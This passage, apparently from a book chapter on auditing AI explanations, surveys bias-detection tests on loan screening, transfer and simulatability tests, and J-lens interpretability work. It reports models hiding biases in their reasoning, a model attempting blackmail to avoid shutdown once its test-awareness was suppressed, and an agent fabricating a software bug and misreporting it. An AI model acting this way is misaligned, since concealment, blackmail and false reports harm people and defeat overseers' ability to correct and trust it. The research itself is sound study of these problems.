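In the experiments above, researchers planted the cues themselves. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for cues that models already use when they screen applications for jobs, loans and university places. A language model read a small sample of the applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers had a model write two versions of every application they tested, one with the factor and one without it, or with its opposite. They flagged a factor if it systematically shifted the tested model's decisions but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

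Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones.

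To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to hide this bias in its reasoning. The method detected 85% of these planted biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly classified the bias as disclosed in every case.

An average shift doesn't show what caused any particular refusal. Suppose eight pairs of applications in every 100 get different decisions, six in favour of the minority applicant and two against. The two against can't come from a preference for minority religions, so they are probably borderline applications that could go either way. If so, about two of the other six are probably borderline too. Only about four of the eight differences would then be due to religion, and the model would be right not to cite it in the others. To find out whether religion affected the decision on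 one applicant, a bank would have to run both versions of that application many times.

The method also counts a factor as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. In the loan task, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast described applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If its decisions had shifted with demographics, that statement would have been false, but the method would have treated the influence as disclosed.

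### Changing the words around a decision

In the tests so far, researchers change something that affects the decision and see whether the explanation changes with it. They can also hold the situation fixed and see whether the explanation changes when it shouldn't. Szeider calls this semantic invariance testing. One example is the experiment with the soothing tool, in which the models rated their strain lower after using the tool, though their task was still impossible.

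The neutral tool had less effect than the soothing one, although the models could choose when to use either. This suggests that the ratings did not fall merely because the models tended to use the soothing tool when their strain was at its peak. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after the soothing tool and did not change after the neutral one. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the tools was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because its ratings were low to begin with. When Szeider told Opus to ignore the soothing language, it stopped using the tool, so he could not tell whether its ratings would still have fallen.

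The lower ratings may still have been true. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill. A patient who reports less pain after taking one may be telling the truth, because his expectations can change what he feels.

An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by asking about a decision the model has already made. Suppose a model has refused a loan. The auditor makes two copies of the conversation, and remarks in one that the bank cares most about savings and in the other that it cares most about steady work. She then asks in each copy why the model refused. Her remarks came after the refusal, so they can't have caused it. If the model cites savings in one copy and employment history in the other, her remarks have influenced its answers, and at least one answer is incomplete or wrong. Consistent answers would not show that the reason given is true.

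### Features nobody can name

An auditor needs a word for a cue to describe it to a model or recognise it in an explanation. Medical images may contain cues that have no name. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied models that infer a patient's race from scans. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, also from 2022, notes that other researchers' models had predicted race accurately from chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms. It calls these results surprising, partly because racial categories are imprecise.

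Researchers can look for the feature such a model uses by removing candidates, such as by cropping out part of the image, blurring the fine detail, or comparing only patients of the same age and build. If the model still predicts race correctly, it doesn't need whatever they removed. But this only rules candidates out, and the model may be combining many faint traces, none of which is necessary on its own.

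*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested models on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including on videos from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well to those other institutions. Further experiments suggested that the models were inferring race indirectly, from known characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients.

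Moving a model to another hospital is another way to change cues. Hearts look much the same there, but the mix of patients may differ. A prediction that fails after the move probably depended on something local. The ultrasound results suggest that a model can seem to have found a mysterious new feature when it is using familiar ones indirectly. They do not explain how other models predict race from X-rays, which contain different information.

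If a hospital added a language model to explain the X-ray predictions, the language model would have to use existing words. It might well name bone density, because that sounds like something a model could see in an X-ray. The hospital could then test whether the predictions depend on bone density, but if they didn't, it would be no closer to finding the real feature.

### When edited cases mislead

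Edited cases can be unnatural. One loan application in Arcuschin and colleagues' study came from a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unusual. The researchers discarded 42% of the factors their model had proposed because the edits also changed other things. An expert who notices that a case is odd may also stop judging as she normally does. Models, too, sometimes show signs of suspecting a test. When the user's message stated a preference outright, such signs appeared in 14.1% of the chains of thought from Kimi K2.6, one of the models Gema and colleagues tested. The researchers left those cases out of their main results.

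Cues can also stand in for one another. Suppose a nurse raises the alarm if a baby is either grey or limp, and most sick babies are both. If an auditor edits a case to remove only one of these signs, the nurse still raises the alarm because of the other. The auditor would wrongly conclude that neither sign matters unless she also tried removing both at once. With ten possible cues, there are 45 pairs to try and more than 1,000 combinations in all.

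The problem is smaller when cues point in opposite directions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes tests on invented tasks, including film reviews that praised the story but criticised the acting. In three of the four models tested, removing one element from cases with conflicting cues changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time. On ordinary tasks, these models' answers had rarely changed when an element was removed. The fourth model changed its answer at least 66% of the time on every task, even when there was only one cue. An auditor therefore learns more from a case where the cues conflict, such as large flat beads, than from removing one of two cues that agree.

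The auditor also has to decide which cue to change, which is easy when the expert has named one. If a sexer says he goes by size, she can change the size and see whether his decisions change too. If they don't, and no other cue could have taken the place of size, his stated reason is wrong, even if she never discovers the real one.

To discover the real cue, an auditor has to guess. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by accident, and a bird-watcher would hardly have thought to wonder about a wader without a tail. Arcuschin and colleagues have a language model do the guessing, so their method can find only factors that the model proposes. When they ran the search five times on the same loan data, they found an effect of the applicant's gender every time, but an effect of English proficiency only four times.

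## Testing whether an explanation lets someone else make the judgement

An auditor can test an explanation by giving it to someone who can't yet make the judgement and seeing whether he then can. Unlike changing a cue, this transfer test doesn't require her to know roughly which cue to change. The one-minute instruction sheet on chick sexing passed this test.

### What goes in and what counts as success

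In a transfer test, the expert explains how she decides, and a novice who has only the explanation judges cases that it doesn't mention. Other novices judge the same cases without the explanation, since common sense alone may get them above chance. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation helped.

The auditor can score the novice against the right answers or against the expert's answers. Suppose a nurse judges 100 infants as sick or well and is right about 90 of them. A trainee who has read her explanation is right about 85. He has learned the task, but perhaps not her way of doing it. If his mistakes were unrelated to hers, they would agree on about 78 infants. If they agree on 93, he has repeated nine of her ten mistakes, which suggests that he uses the same signs. However, some infants are easy for anyone to misjudge, so the auditor should also check how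 many of those nine mistakes are made by people who haven't read the nurse's explanation.

### Reasons written for artificial shapes

Hegdé and Bart ran a test of this kind with objects that nobody had seen before, grey computer-generated shapes called digital embryos. The embryos came in two categories, P and Q, that differed only subtly. Each screen showed a labelled P, a labelled Q and a third embryo between them to classify. People started at chance. Their only teaching was the correct label after each answer, and they needed an average of 19 rounds of 40 trials to get about 80% right reliably.

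These newly trained experts then wrote a reason for each decision. The researchers told them that a good reason would let someone who had never seen the categories do the task using only that reason. The experts also rated from 0 to 100 how fully each reason accounted for the decision. Novices then classified the same embryos, given the expert's reason, the expert's decision, both or neither.

Without help, the novices did no better than chance. The expert's reasons alone helped modestly. The expert's decisions alone helped more, and adding the reasons made no further difference, probably because the novices just copied the expert's answer.

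Some reasons helped novices much more than others. One expert wrote "Triangle at the end of the neck vein is shadowy for Q", and novices who read this classified the embryo correctly 77.7% of the time. The same expert explained another correct decision by writing "Q has harsher shading than P", and novices who read that were never right. The expert had rated the helpful reason at 52 and the useless one at 100. The novices had no trouble understanding either reason.

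The researchers chose these examples for their extreme results, so luck may explain part of the contrast. But reasons that pointed to a specific place tended to help more than reasons about the embryo's overall look. The experts' ratings of their own reasons did not predict how well novices would do with them. Novices' ratings of how understandable each reason was were also practically unrelated to their ratings of how well it accounted for the decision (r = .07). So an auditor can't find the useful reasons by asking the writer which ones are good, or by picking the ones that read clearly.

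When the researchers gave the same novices the same material but said it came from other novices, the readers' judgements fell back to chance, even when they could see the decisions. A transfer test therefore partly measures how much readers trust the writer, so an auditor who compares two explanations should describe their authors in the same way.

Another problem with the design was that the novices judged the same embryos that the reasons described, and some reasons revealed the expert's verdict. One expert, who had wrongly called a Q embryo a P, wrote that its shading was "more similar to P than Q". Novices who read this were right only 2.5% of the time, so they had presumably followed the verdict. In a further experiment, the researchers secretly paired the reasons with decisions about other embryos. The novices did worse but still beat chance, and they fell to chance only when the researchers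 also mixed up the labels on the sample embryos. Hegdé and Bart take this to suggest that the novices were checking the reasons against the images. Testing the novices on new embryos would have been more convincing.

The study had 13 participants, and only four novices took part in the main comparison, so it is poor evidence of how much reasons help in general. It does provide good evidence that reasons can differ greatly in value without the writer noticing. Digital embryos also have no established vocabulary, whereas a radiologist has learned hundreds of terms for what she sees.

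### Guidance from experts and guidance from their work

If experts describe their own skill badly, someone who studies their decisions might describe it better. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They used online conversations with young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given instead.

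Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned the answers into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced an eight-step guide that begins with acknowledging the pupil's effort and ends with encouragement. For comparison, Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a guide limited to three steps, and another without seeing any conversations.

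They then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics. Each person read one of the guides or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average fell short of the expert teachers' average on the same mistakes.

| Guidance | Novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
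| Three steps, from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| Eight steps, by GPT-4o from conversations | 91 | −0.09 |
| Three steps, by GPT-4o from conversations | 94 | 0.46 |
| Nine steps, by GPT-4o without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |

The eight-step guide beat the experts' own guide by about half a point, which is unlikely to be chance. Its advantage was 0.82 points in caring, but the researchers found no reliable difference in usefulness. The caring result is not surprising, because the eight-step guide explicitly tells tutors to acknowledge effort, while the experts' guide mentions encouragement only as one option in a long list.

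It is unclear how much of this was the experts' tacit knowledge. In one example from Cho and colleagues, a pupil says Mike has ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice tutor and the expert both praise the attempt, but only the expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three. The guides' format also mattered. When GPT-4o had to fit what it found into three steps, its guide did no better than the experts' guide, so the experts may have known more than their three steps could convey. The novices also saw only one version of each guide, and another eight-step version might have done better or worse.

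GPT-4o both wrote the winning guide and graded the replies, so its grades may have been biased towards the kind of tutoring the guide recommended. The researchers had xAI's Grok regrade the replies, with similar results. They also asked eight experienced tutors to rate a sample of 40 replies. The tutors' ratings correlated .79 with GPT-4o's for caring but only .54 for usefulness, so the automatic scores are least reliable on whether a reply would help. No pupils responded to the novices' replies, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have learned more from them.

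Higher scores don't require knowledge of these particular experts either. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general teaching tips from two university websites raised the overall score about as much as the guides it had derived from the conversations. But replies written with the tips scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness than those written with the guides, which is some evidence that the model had learned something about mathematics tutoring from the conversations.

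Cho and colleagues' experiment shows that a guide derived from experts' work can help novices score higher than the experts' own guide does, which is a narrower claim than the one in their title. They did not check whether expert tutors go through the eight steps.

### Chess ideas taught without words

A transfer test can fail simply because nobody has words for what the expert knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) avoided words altogether in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers wanted to find ideas in its network that grandmasters lacked and teach those ideas to grandmasters.

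They represented each idea as a list of numbers, *v*, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present in a position. To find a *v*, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered, and required that

score of chosen line after move *t* ≥ score of inferior line after move *t*, for every move *t*

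Many lists satisfy this condition, so they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total, ignoring signs. This pushes most of the numbers to zero and leaves a simpler idea.

The researchers tested whether each candidate idea could be taught to another program. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's moves in positions where the idea applied, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped the ideas that patterns in human games could explain just as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

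The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on puzzles for three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same ideas. Nobody named or described the ideas. In one example position, most players would capture with a rook to press an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero moves its queen away and regroups on the other side of the board, which takes longer but is the only way to keep its advantage.

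The four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. They did better on eight of the 13 ideas and worse on two.

The grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as to look for strange quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely for players who look for hidden moves all the time. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested this, but with only four grandmasters, the researchers had nobody to spare for one. They did make this comparison with the early version of the program, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

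Teaching by example would leave an auditor with another difficulty. A grandmaster who has absorbed one of AlphaZero's ideas may be no better than the program at putting it into words, so the auditor could still lack an explanation. The grandmasters could explain the ideas in part. One said a queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn, and added that the plan behind it was "not natural". But Schut and colleagues warn that any label for these ideas tends to oversimplify them.

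### Teaching doctors to see what a network sees

Medical researchers have tried to put a neural network's cues into words before teaching them. Ophthalmologists can't tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but neural networks can. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. In pairs of one man's eye and one woman's from new patients, it gave the man's eye the higher score for maleness 66% or 73% of the time, depending on where the photographs came from.

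To look for possible differences between men's and women's retinas, the researchers made heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the network's answers. They also used a program that altered photographs until the network scored them as more typical of a man or a woman. The "male" versions acquired thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and a more prominent optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers drew up 14 hypotheses from these pictures. Nine held in 100 new photographs, and five of those held again in 400 more. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more junctions, more vessel coverage in one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic disc.

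The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. The lesson took about 15 minutes and used descriptions, illustrations and 50 practice pairs with feedback. Before the lesson, both groups picked the man's eye from a pair about 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

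They might have learned from the feedback without the descriptions, since Marris and colleagues' novices learned to grade livers just as well from the correct grades alone. But Hegdé and Bart's participants needed about 760 trials to learn their shapes from feedback alone, so 50 pairs seem unlikely to account for such a large improvement. Testing a group that had only the practice pairs would have shown whether the feedback was enough.

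As Delavari and colleagues make clear, the experiment did not test whether the network uses the five differences. They used the heat maps and altered photographs to form hypotheses, then checked those hypotheses against real men's and women's eyes, not against the network's decisions. The differences are real and doctors can learn them, but the network might rely mainly on something else. To find out, someone would have to alter a photograph, for instance by lightening the area around the optic disc, and see whether the network's answer changed.

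### Predicting what a model will answer next

Researchers who want to know about the model itself can use a simulatability test. A reader sees the model's answer to a question and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer an altered version of the question.

Suppose a language model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low savings as the reason. A reader who believes this explanation will expect an approval if the savings double, and another rejection if only the address changes. The researcher submits the altered applications to the model in new conversations and counts how many of the reader's predictions match the model's decisions, whether or not those decisions are sound.

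Another reader makes the same predictions after seeing the refusal without the explanation. He will often be right too, because anyone can guess that more savings help. If he gets 70 out of 100 right and the reader with the explanation gets 82, the explanation has removed 12 of the 30 possible errors:

gain = (0.82 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.40

Both readers have to see the original decision. Otherwise the decision itself might produce the gain, as it did for Hegdé and Bart's novices. An explanation such as "I considered all the relevant factors" would produce no gain, however reasonable it sounded. The researcher can also show a third reader a different model's explanation of the same refusal. If that helps just as much, the test gives no evidence that the first model has privileged access to its reasons.

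The results of the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues suggest that a reader who used GPT-4o's reported weights to predict its choice between two new flats or refrigerators should be right about 68% of the time, or about 77% after the model's extra training in reporting. These estimates are based on the correlations between reported and captured weights, and assume that the weights follow bell curves and that the model always applies its captured weights exactly. Because the experiment used randomly chosen weights, nearly all of the reader's success beyond guessing would come from the reports.

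Explanations can score well on average and still mislead an auditor about the decisions she most needs to know about. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely cited religion when religion had changed a loan decision. A reader of its explanations would have predicted the same decision with or without the applicant's religion. If the decision changed in eight of every 100 pairs, he would have been right 92% of the time and missed the effect completely. The score therefore depends on which alterations the researcher picks, and she again has to suspect an unmentioned cue to pick alterations that would expose it.

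### Useful explanations and faithful ones

The main weakness of transfer tests is that an explanation can teach the task and still misdescribe how its author does it. A nurse might react to a baby's colour but teach her trainees to watch its breathing. If both are signs of infection, the trainees will learn to spot sick babies and her explanation will pass, even though it is wrong about her. That is enough for a hospital that wants more good nurses, but it doesn't help the hospital predict when this nurse will make mistakes. New lighting that changes how skin looks might mislead her, for example, and her explanation leaves out colour.

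Efforts to make explanations more useful could make this worse. Reasons about specific places helped novices most, so experts would naturally be trained to give them. But Hegdé and Bart warn that if an expert really judges by the overall shape, her new reasons will no longer describe what she does, and her decisions may get worse if she starts looking for things that are easy to point at.

A faithful explanation can also fail the test because it is too detailed to use. One of the AlphaZero layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. A list of the numbers that define one of AlphaZero's ideas might describe part of its processing quite accurately, but no grandmaster could play chess from it. The researchers had to turn the list into example positions, and the grandmasters may have learned a different idea from those examples.

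Some explanations fail only because the reader lacks experience. Three of Hegdé and Bart's novices found the wording of the experts' reasons equally clear before and after learning the categories themselves, but afterwards they rated the reasons as accounting better for the decisions. "Harsher shading" may mean something definite to someone who has seen hundreds of embryos. An auditor who tests an explanation only on complete beginners could reject a true one, so she should also test it on people who know the field but can't yet make this particular judgement.

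Simulatability tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they check whether the reader can predict the model's own behaviour. But a reader can predict behaviour correctly from an explanation that gives the wrong cause. For example, a chick sexer who goes by the bead's shape but says he goes by its size will still pass if size and shape agree in every test case.

When a transfer test shows that people can do a task from written instructions, the auditor can check the instructions directly. For example, she can ask whether long blood vessels would still indicate a man's eye in older patients, even if she doesn't know how the network that suggested the idea works. If the instructions work as well as the expert does, a hospital might use them in the expert's place. If they work less well, the cases that the expert gets right and the trainee gets wrong show where the instructions leave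 something out, and are good ones to ask the expert about next.

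## Looking inside a model for the link between decision and report

An auditor who checked a language model's sums and asked how it had worked them out could be satisfied by an explanation that doesn't match the computation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked one of the company's Claude models how it had done a sum. The model answered that it had added the ones, carried the one and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the researchers had also traced the computation through the network, and found that one path estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment that the model's account of its addition had little to do with how it got the result.

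This explanation would pass a transfer test, because anyone who follows it will add correctly. Changing the numbers would not reveal that the model used a different method, since both methods give the same sums. Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted this kind of answer, a sensible theory of how people solve such problems.

One example doesn't show how often this happens. To find out when a model's explanation can be true, researchers need to know which of the model's computations can affect that explanation.

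### Reading what a model is ready to say

Each layer of a language model takes the activations from the earlier layers and adds to them, and the activations after the last layer determine how likely each next word is. The model may be able to talk about some of the information in its middle layers, while the rest only helps to produce the next word.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool to tell these apart, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Suppose someone nudges one activation in a middle layer very slightly. The final activations will shift a little, both at that point in the text and at later points. A Jacobian is a table of all these sensitivities, with one entry for the effect of each middle activation on each final one. The researchers, who also work at Anthropic, averaged this table over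 many positions in 1,000 pieces of text:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in middle activations)

They could then take any list of middle activations, *h*, and calculate

word scores = W × J × *h*

where W is the network's own table for turning final activations into scores for words. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The words with the highest scores are the ones that *h* would typically make the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging matters because an activation may favour a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

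For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the J-lens gives a high score to "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

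Swapping "spider" for "ant" might have worked only because the pattern for "ant" contains a bit of "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. Those swaps worked at later layers than the animal swaps, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs.

Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own pattern, or J-lens vector. The J-space consists of all activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. Any list of activations splits into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The first part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

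The small part inside the J-space affects what the model says far more than the rest. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped its representation of that item for that of another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part inside the J-space, but in 5% when they swapped only the rest, which held about 93% of the variation. When they swapped only the rest and also kept the new item from entering the J-space later on, it was never among the top five.

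The J-lens is designed to find activations that affect words, so we should expect the J-space to affect reports. More interestingly, the same activations also affect reasoning that the model never writes down, as in the question about the spider. If a decision and its explanation both draw on the J-space, the explanation may be grounded in what produced the decision.

### What runs outside the J-space

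Many of the model's computations do not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

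The researchers found the same split with line length. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage that has line breaks at a regular width, so it must keep some track of how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

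The model's report of the line length is normally accurate, presumably because the number it reports and the count it uses for line breaks come from the same earlier processing. After the swap, however, the two can differ, and an auditor who asked about the line length would get a confident answer unrelated to where the line ended.

Finding a word in the J-lens does not show that the model is using it, either. "Spanish" appeared there about as often when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language, but only the naming depended on it. Chains of thought present auditors with the same difficulty, since a mention of a cue doesn't prove that the cue mattered. To learn whether the model is using what she finds in the J-lens, an auditor has to change it and see whether the model's output changes.

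The researchers also suppressed the J-space more broadly. At each point in the text, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 kinds of task. It still did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero when they suppressed the widest range of layers. On several other tasks, including translation, summaries and sonnets, it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

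This pattern complicates auditing a model by asking for its reasons. Chick sexing is a quick classification, and perhaps so are many of the decisions that a bank or hospital would give to a fine-tuned model. If the model makes them without relying on the J-space, its explanation has to come from somewhere else. But Gurnee and colleagues did not test loan decisions or scans, and they say they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

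### Thoughts that never reach the answer

The J-lens can also pick up things the model could say but doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made its answer begin with the option it had not preferred and let it continue. In 88% of cases, it argued for that option, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended photographs they had not chosen. However, straight after the forced choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens. This signal was much weaker when the forced choice was the one the model preferred, or when the researchers forced the model to state a wrong fact.

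Nobody knows whether people in the choice blindness experiments had a similar unspoken objection. An auditor who read only the model's answer would have found a fluent defence and no sign of an objection.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that discovers from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After this change, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its remark about a test had therefore described something that influenced its behaviour. Other reasons also mattered, since the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail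 is wrong.

This is the internal version of changing a cue. Only the model's recognition of the emails as artificial changed, while the emails stayed the same. No edit to the emails could have separated their content from that recognition so cleanly.

Training a model to talk about its principles can change how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful answers about its principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, having it write progress summaries for tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one. On a dishonesty scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. The score rose back to 0.22 when they suppressed the ethical words that the training had made more active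 in the model.

Training a model to give better reasons may thus change how the model decides. That was the company's aim in this case, but if it had wanted to learn how the original model decided, it would have changed what it was trying to examine, as Baranowski did when he had psychologists talk through their judgements.

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single word, or piece of a word, in the model's vocabulary, so a reader has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. A feature with no name, such as whatever lets a network tell men's retinas from women's, might therefore never appear in a readable form. The J-lens also lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readings. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model could carry out well-practised misbehaviour outside the J-space.

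### The comparison with human introspection

The J-space is inspired by global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Dehaene, Naccache and others developed into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel without our awareness. We become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace, from which it can reach all the other processes, including speech. We can therefore report what is in the workspace but not what the specialised processes are doing.

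Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space a landmark finding. They think people have genuine introspection, but that it is largely limited to slow, step-by-step computations, which is close to what Ericsson and Simon concluded. They suspect the J-space has a similar limit and cite the addition case as a hint of it, though they admit the evidence is still thin. If they are right, a model should explain a decision best when it reached the decision through intermediate steps it could have named.

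They also list differences between the human workspace and the model's. The human workspace depends on loops that keep information active in the brain, whereas a language model computes each word in a single pass through its layers. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, far more than the three or four items people can hold in mind, although many of the vectors overlap in meaning. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words appeared in the J-lens at any moment.

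Dehaene and Naccache helped to create the theory that the J-space seems to support, so they are not neutral judges. But they pressed the Anthropic team for harder tests, and that exchange led to some of the team's later experiments. In one, the prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to avoid naming the country. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space made the model fail about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked. The same word can therefore serve different functions in different layers, and an auditor who removes it from all of them at once may miss this.

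The theory is mainly about consciousness, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The relevant point for an audit is that the model can put only some of its information into words.

### A model that learned to choose before it could report

The experiments on the J-space show that a report can draw on the same information as a decision, but an auditor can't tell from them whether a particular model's reports about its preferences do. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a way to test this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They call a model's account of itself faithful if it matches what the model does, so a faithful report may still not be grounded.

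The researchers used the design by Plunkett and colleagues, with its invented characters and random weights. Their main model was Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed and released with its network weights. They left the original network unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the output of the network's layers. The training examples covered 100 characters and included choices but no reports.

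The researchers saved copies of the model during training. For each character, they estimated each copy's captured weights from 16 new choices and averaged its stated weights from 24 reports. The table gives the correlations.

| Training steps | Captured weights and intended weights | Captured weights and stated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

After 1,000 steps, the model chose well but described its choices poorly. By 3,000 steps it did both well, although nobody had trained it to report anything. An auditor who saw only the choices would have noticed a small improvement and missed that the reports had become much more accurate.

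The result depended on the size of the model. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well as the largest, but their reports did not recover. Two of them ended up with negative correlations, meaning they tended to report the opposite of their preferences. Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this. Of the two Google Gemma 4 models they tested, only the larger learned to report well, and its choices and reports improved together.

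The accuracy of the reports also depended on whether the model could reason before answering. In the main tests, it had to answer immediately. When the researchers let the same copies write out their reasoning first, the early copy's reports were comparatively accurate too. The early copy may therefore have had the information but been unable to use it in an immediate answer. It might have worked through a few hypothetical choices and inferred its weights from those. This comparison came from a single training run, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at its better answers.

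### Where the preferences sit

Atkinson and colleagues next removed parts of the adapter, layer by layer, to see where it stored the preferences. In the later, faithful copy, the removals affected choices and reports five or six layers earlier in the network than in the early copy. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if that preference is stored early enough for the parts that produce words to use it.

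To test this idea, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, so the model had to learn the preferences in those layers. Its reports had been inaccurate when they trained all its layers. Now it still learned to choose, and its reports became markedly more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the reports were no better than chance or even tended to be wrong, so the improvement can't have come just from training fewer layers.

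Plunkett's models might have learned to make their choices and to describe them separately. The new results fit a simpler explanation, in which a model that reports its preference accurately stores that preference once and uses it both to choose and to report. If a developer changed the preference, the report should change too.

### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

To check whether choosing and reporting use the same parts, Atkinson and colleagues trained pairs of even smaller adapters, with one added to the early copy of the model and the other to the later copy. Both adapters in a pair learned one new character's preferences from the same examples. The copies had already learned how to do the task in general, so the new adapters mainly had to store those preferences. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later copy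 reported accurately.

The researchers used attribution patching to estimate the effects of all the parts of each adapter together, because switching off one part at a time would have taken a separate run for every part. They turned up the whole adapter from nothing to full strength in seven steps. At each step, they calculated how much a tiny change in each part's output would bring the model's answer closer to the answer it gives with the full adapter. They multiplied this sensitivity by the part's actual output and averaged over the steps to get the part's score.

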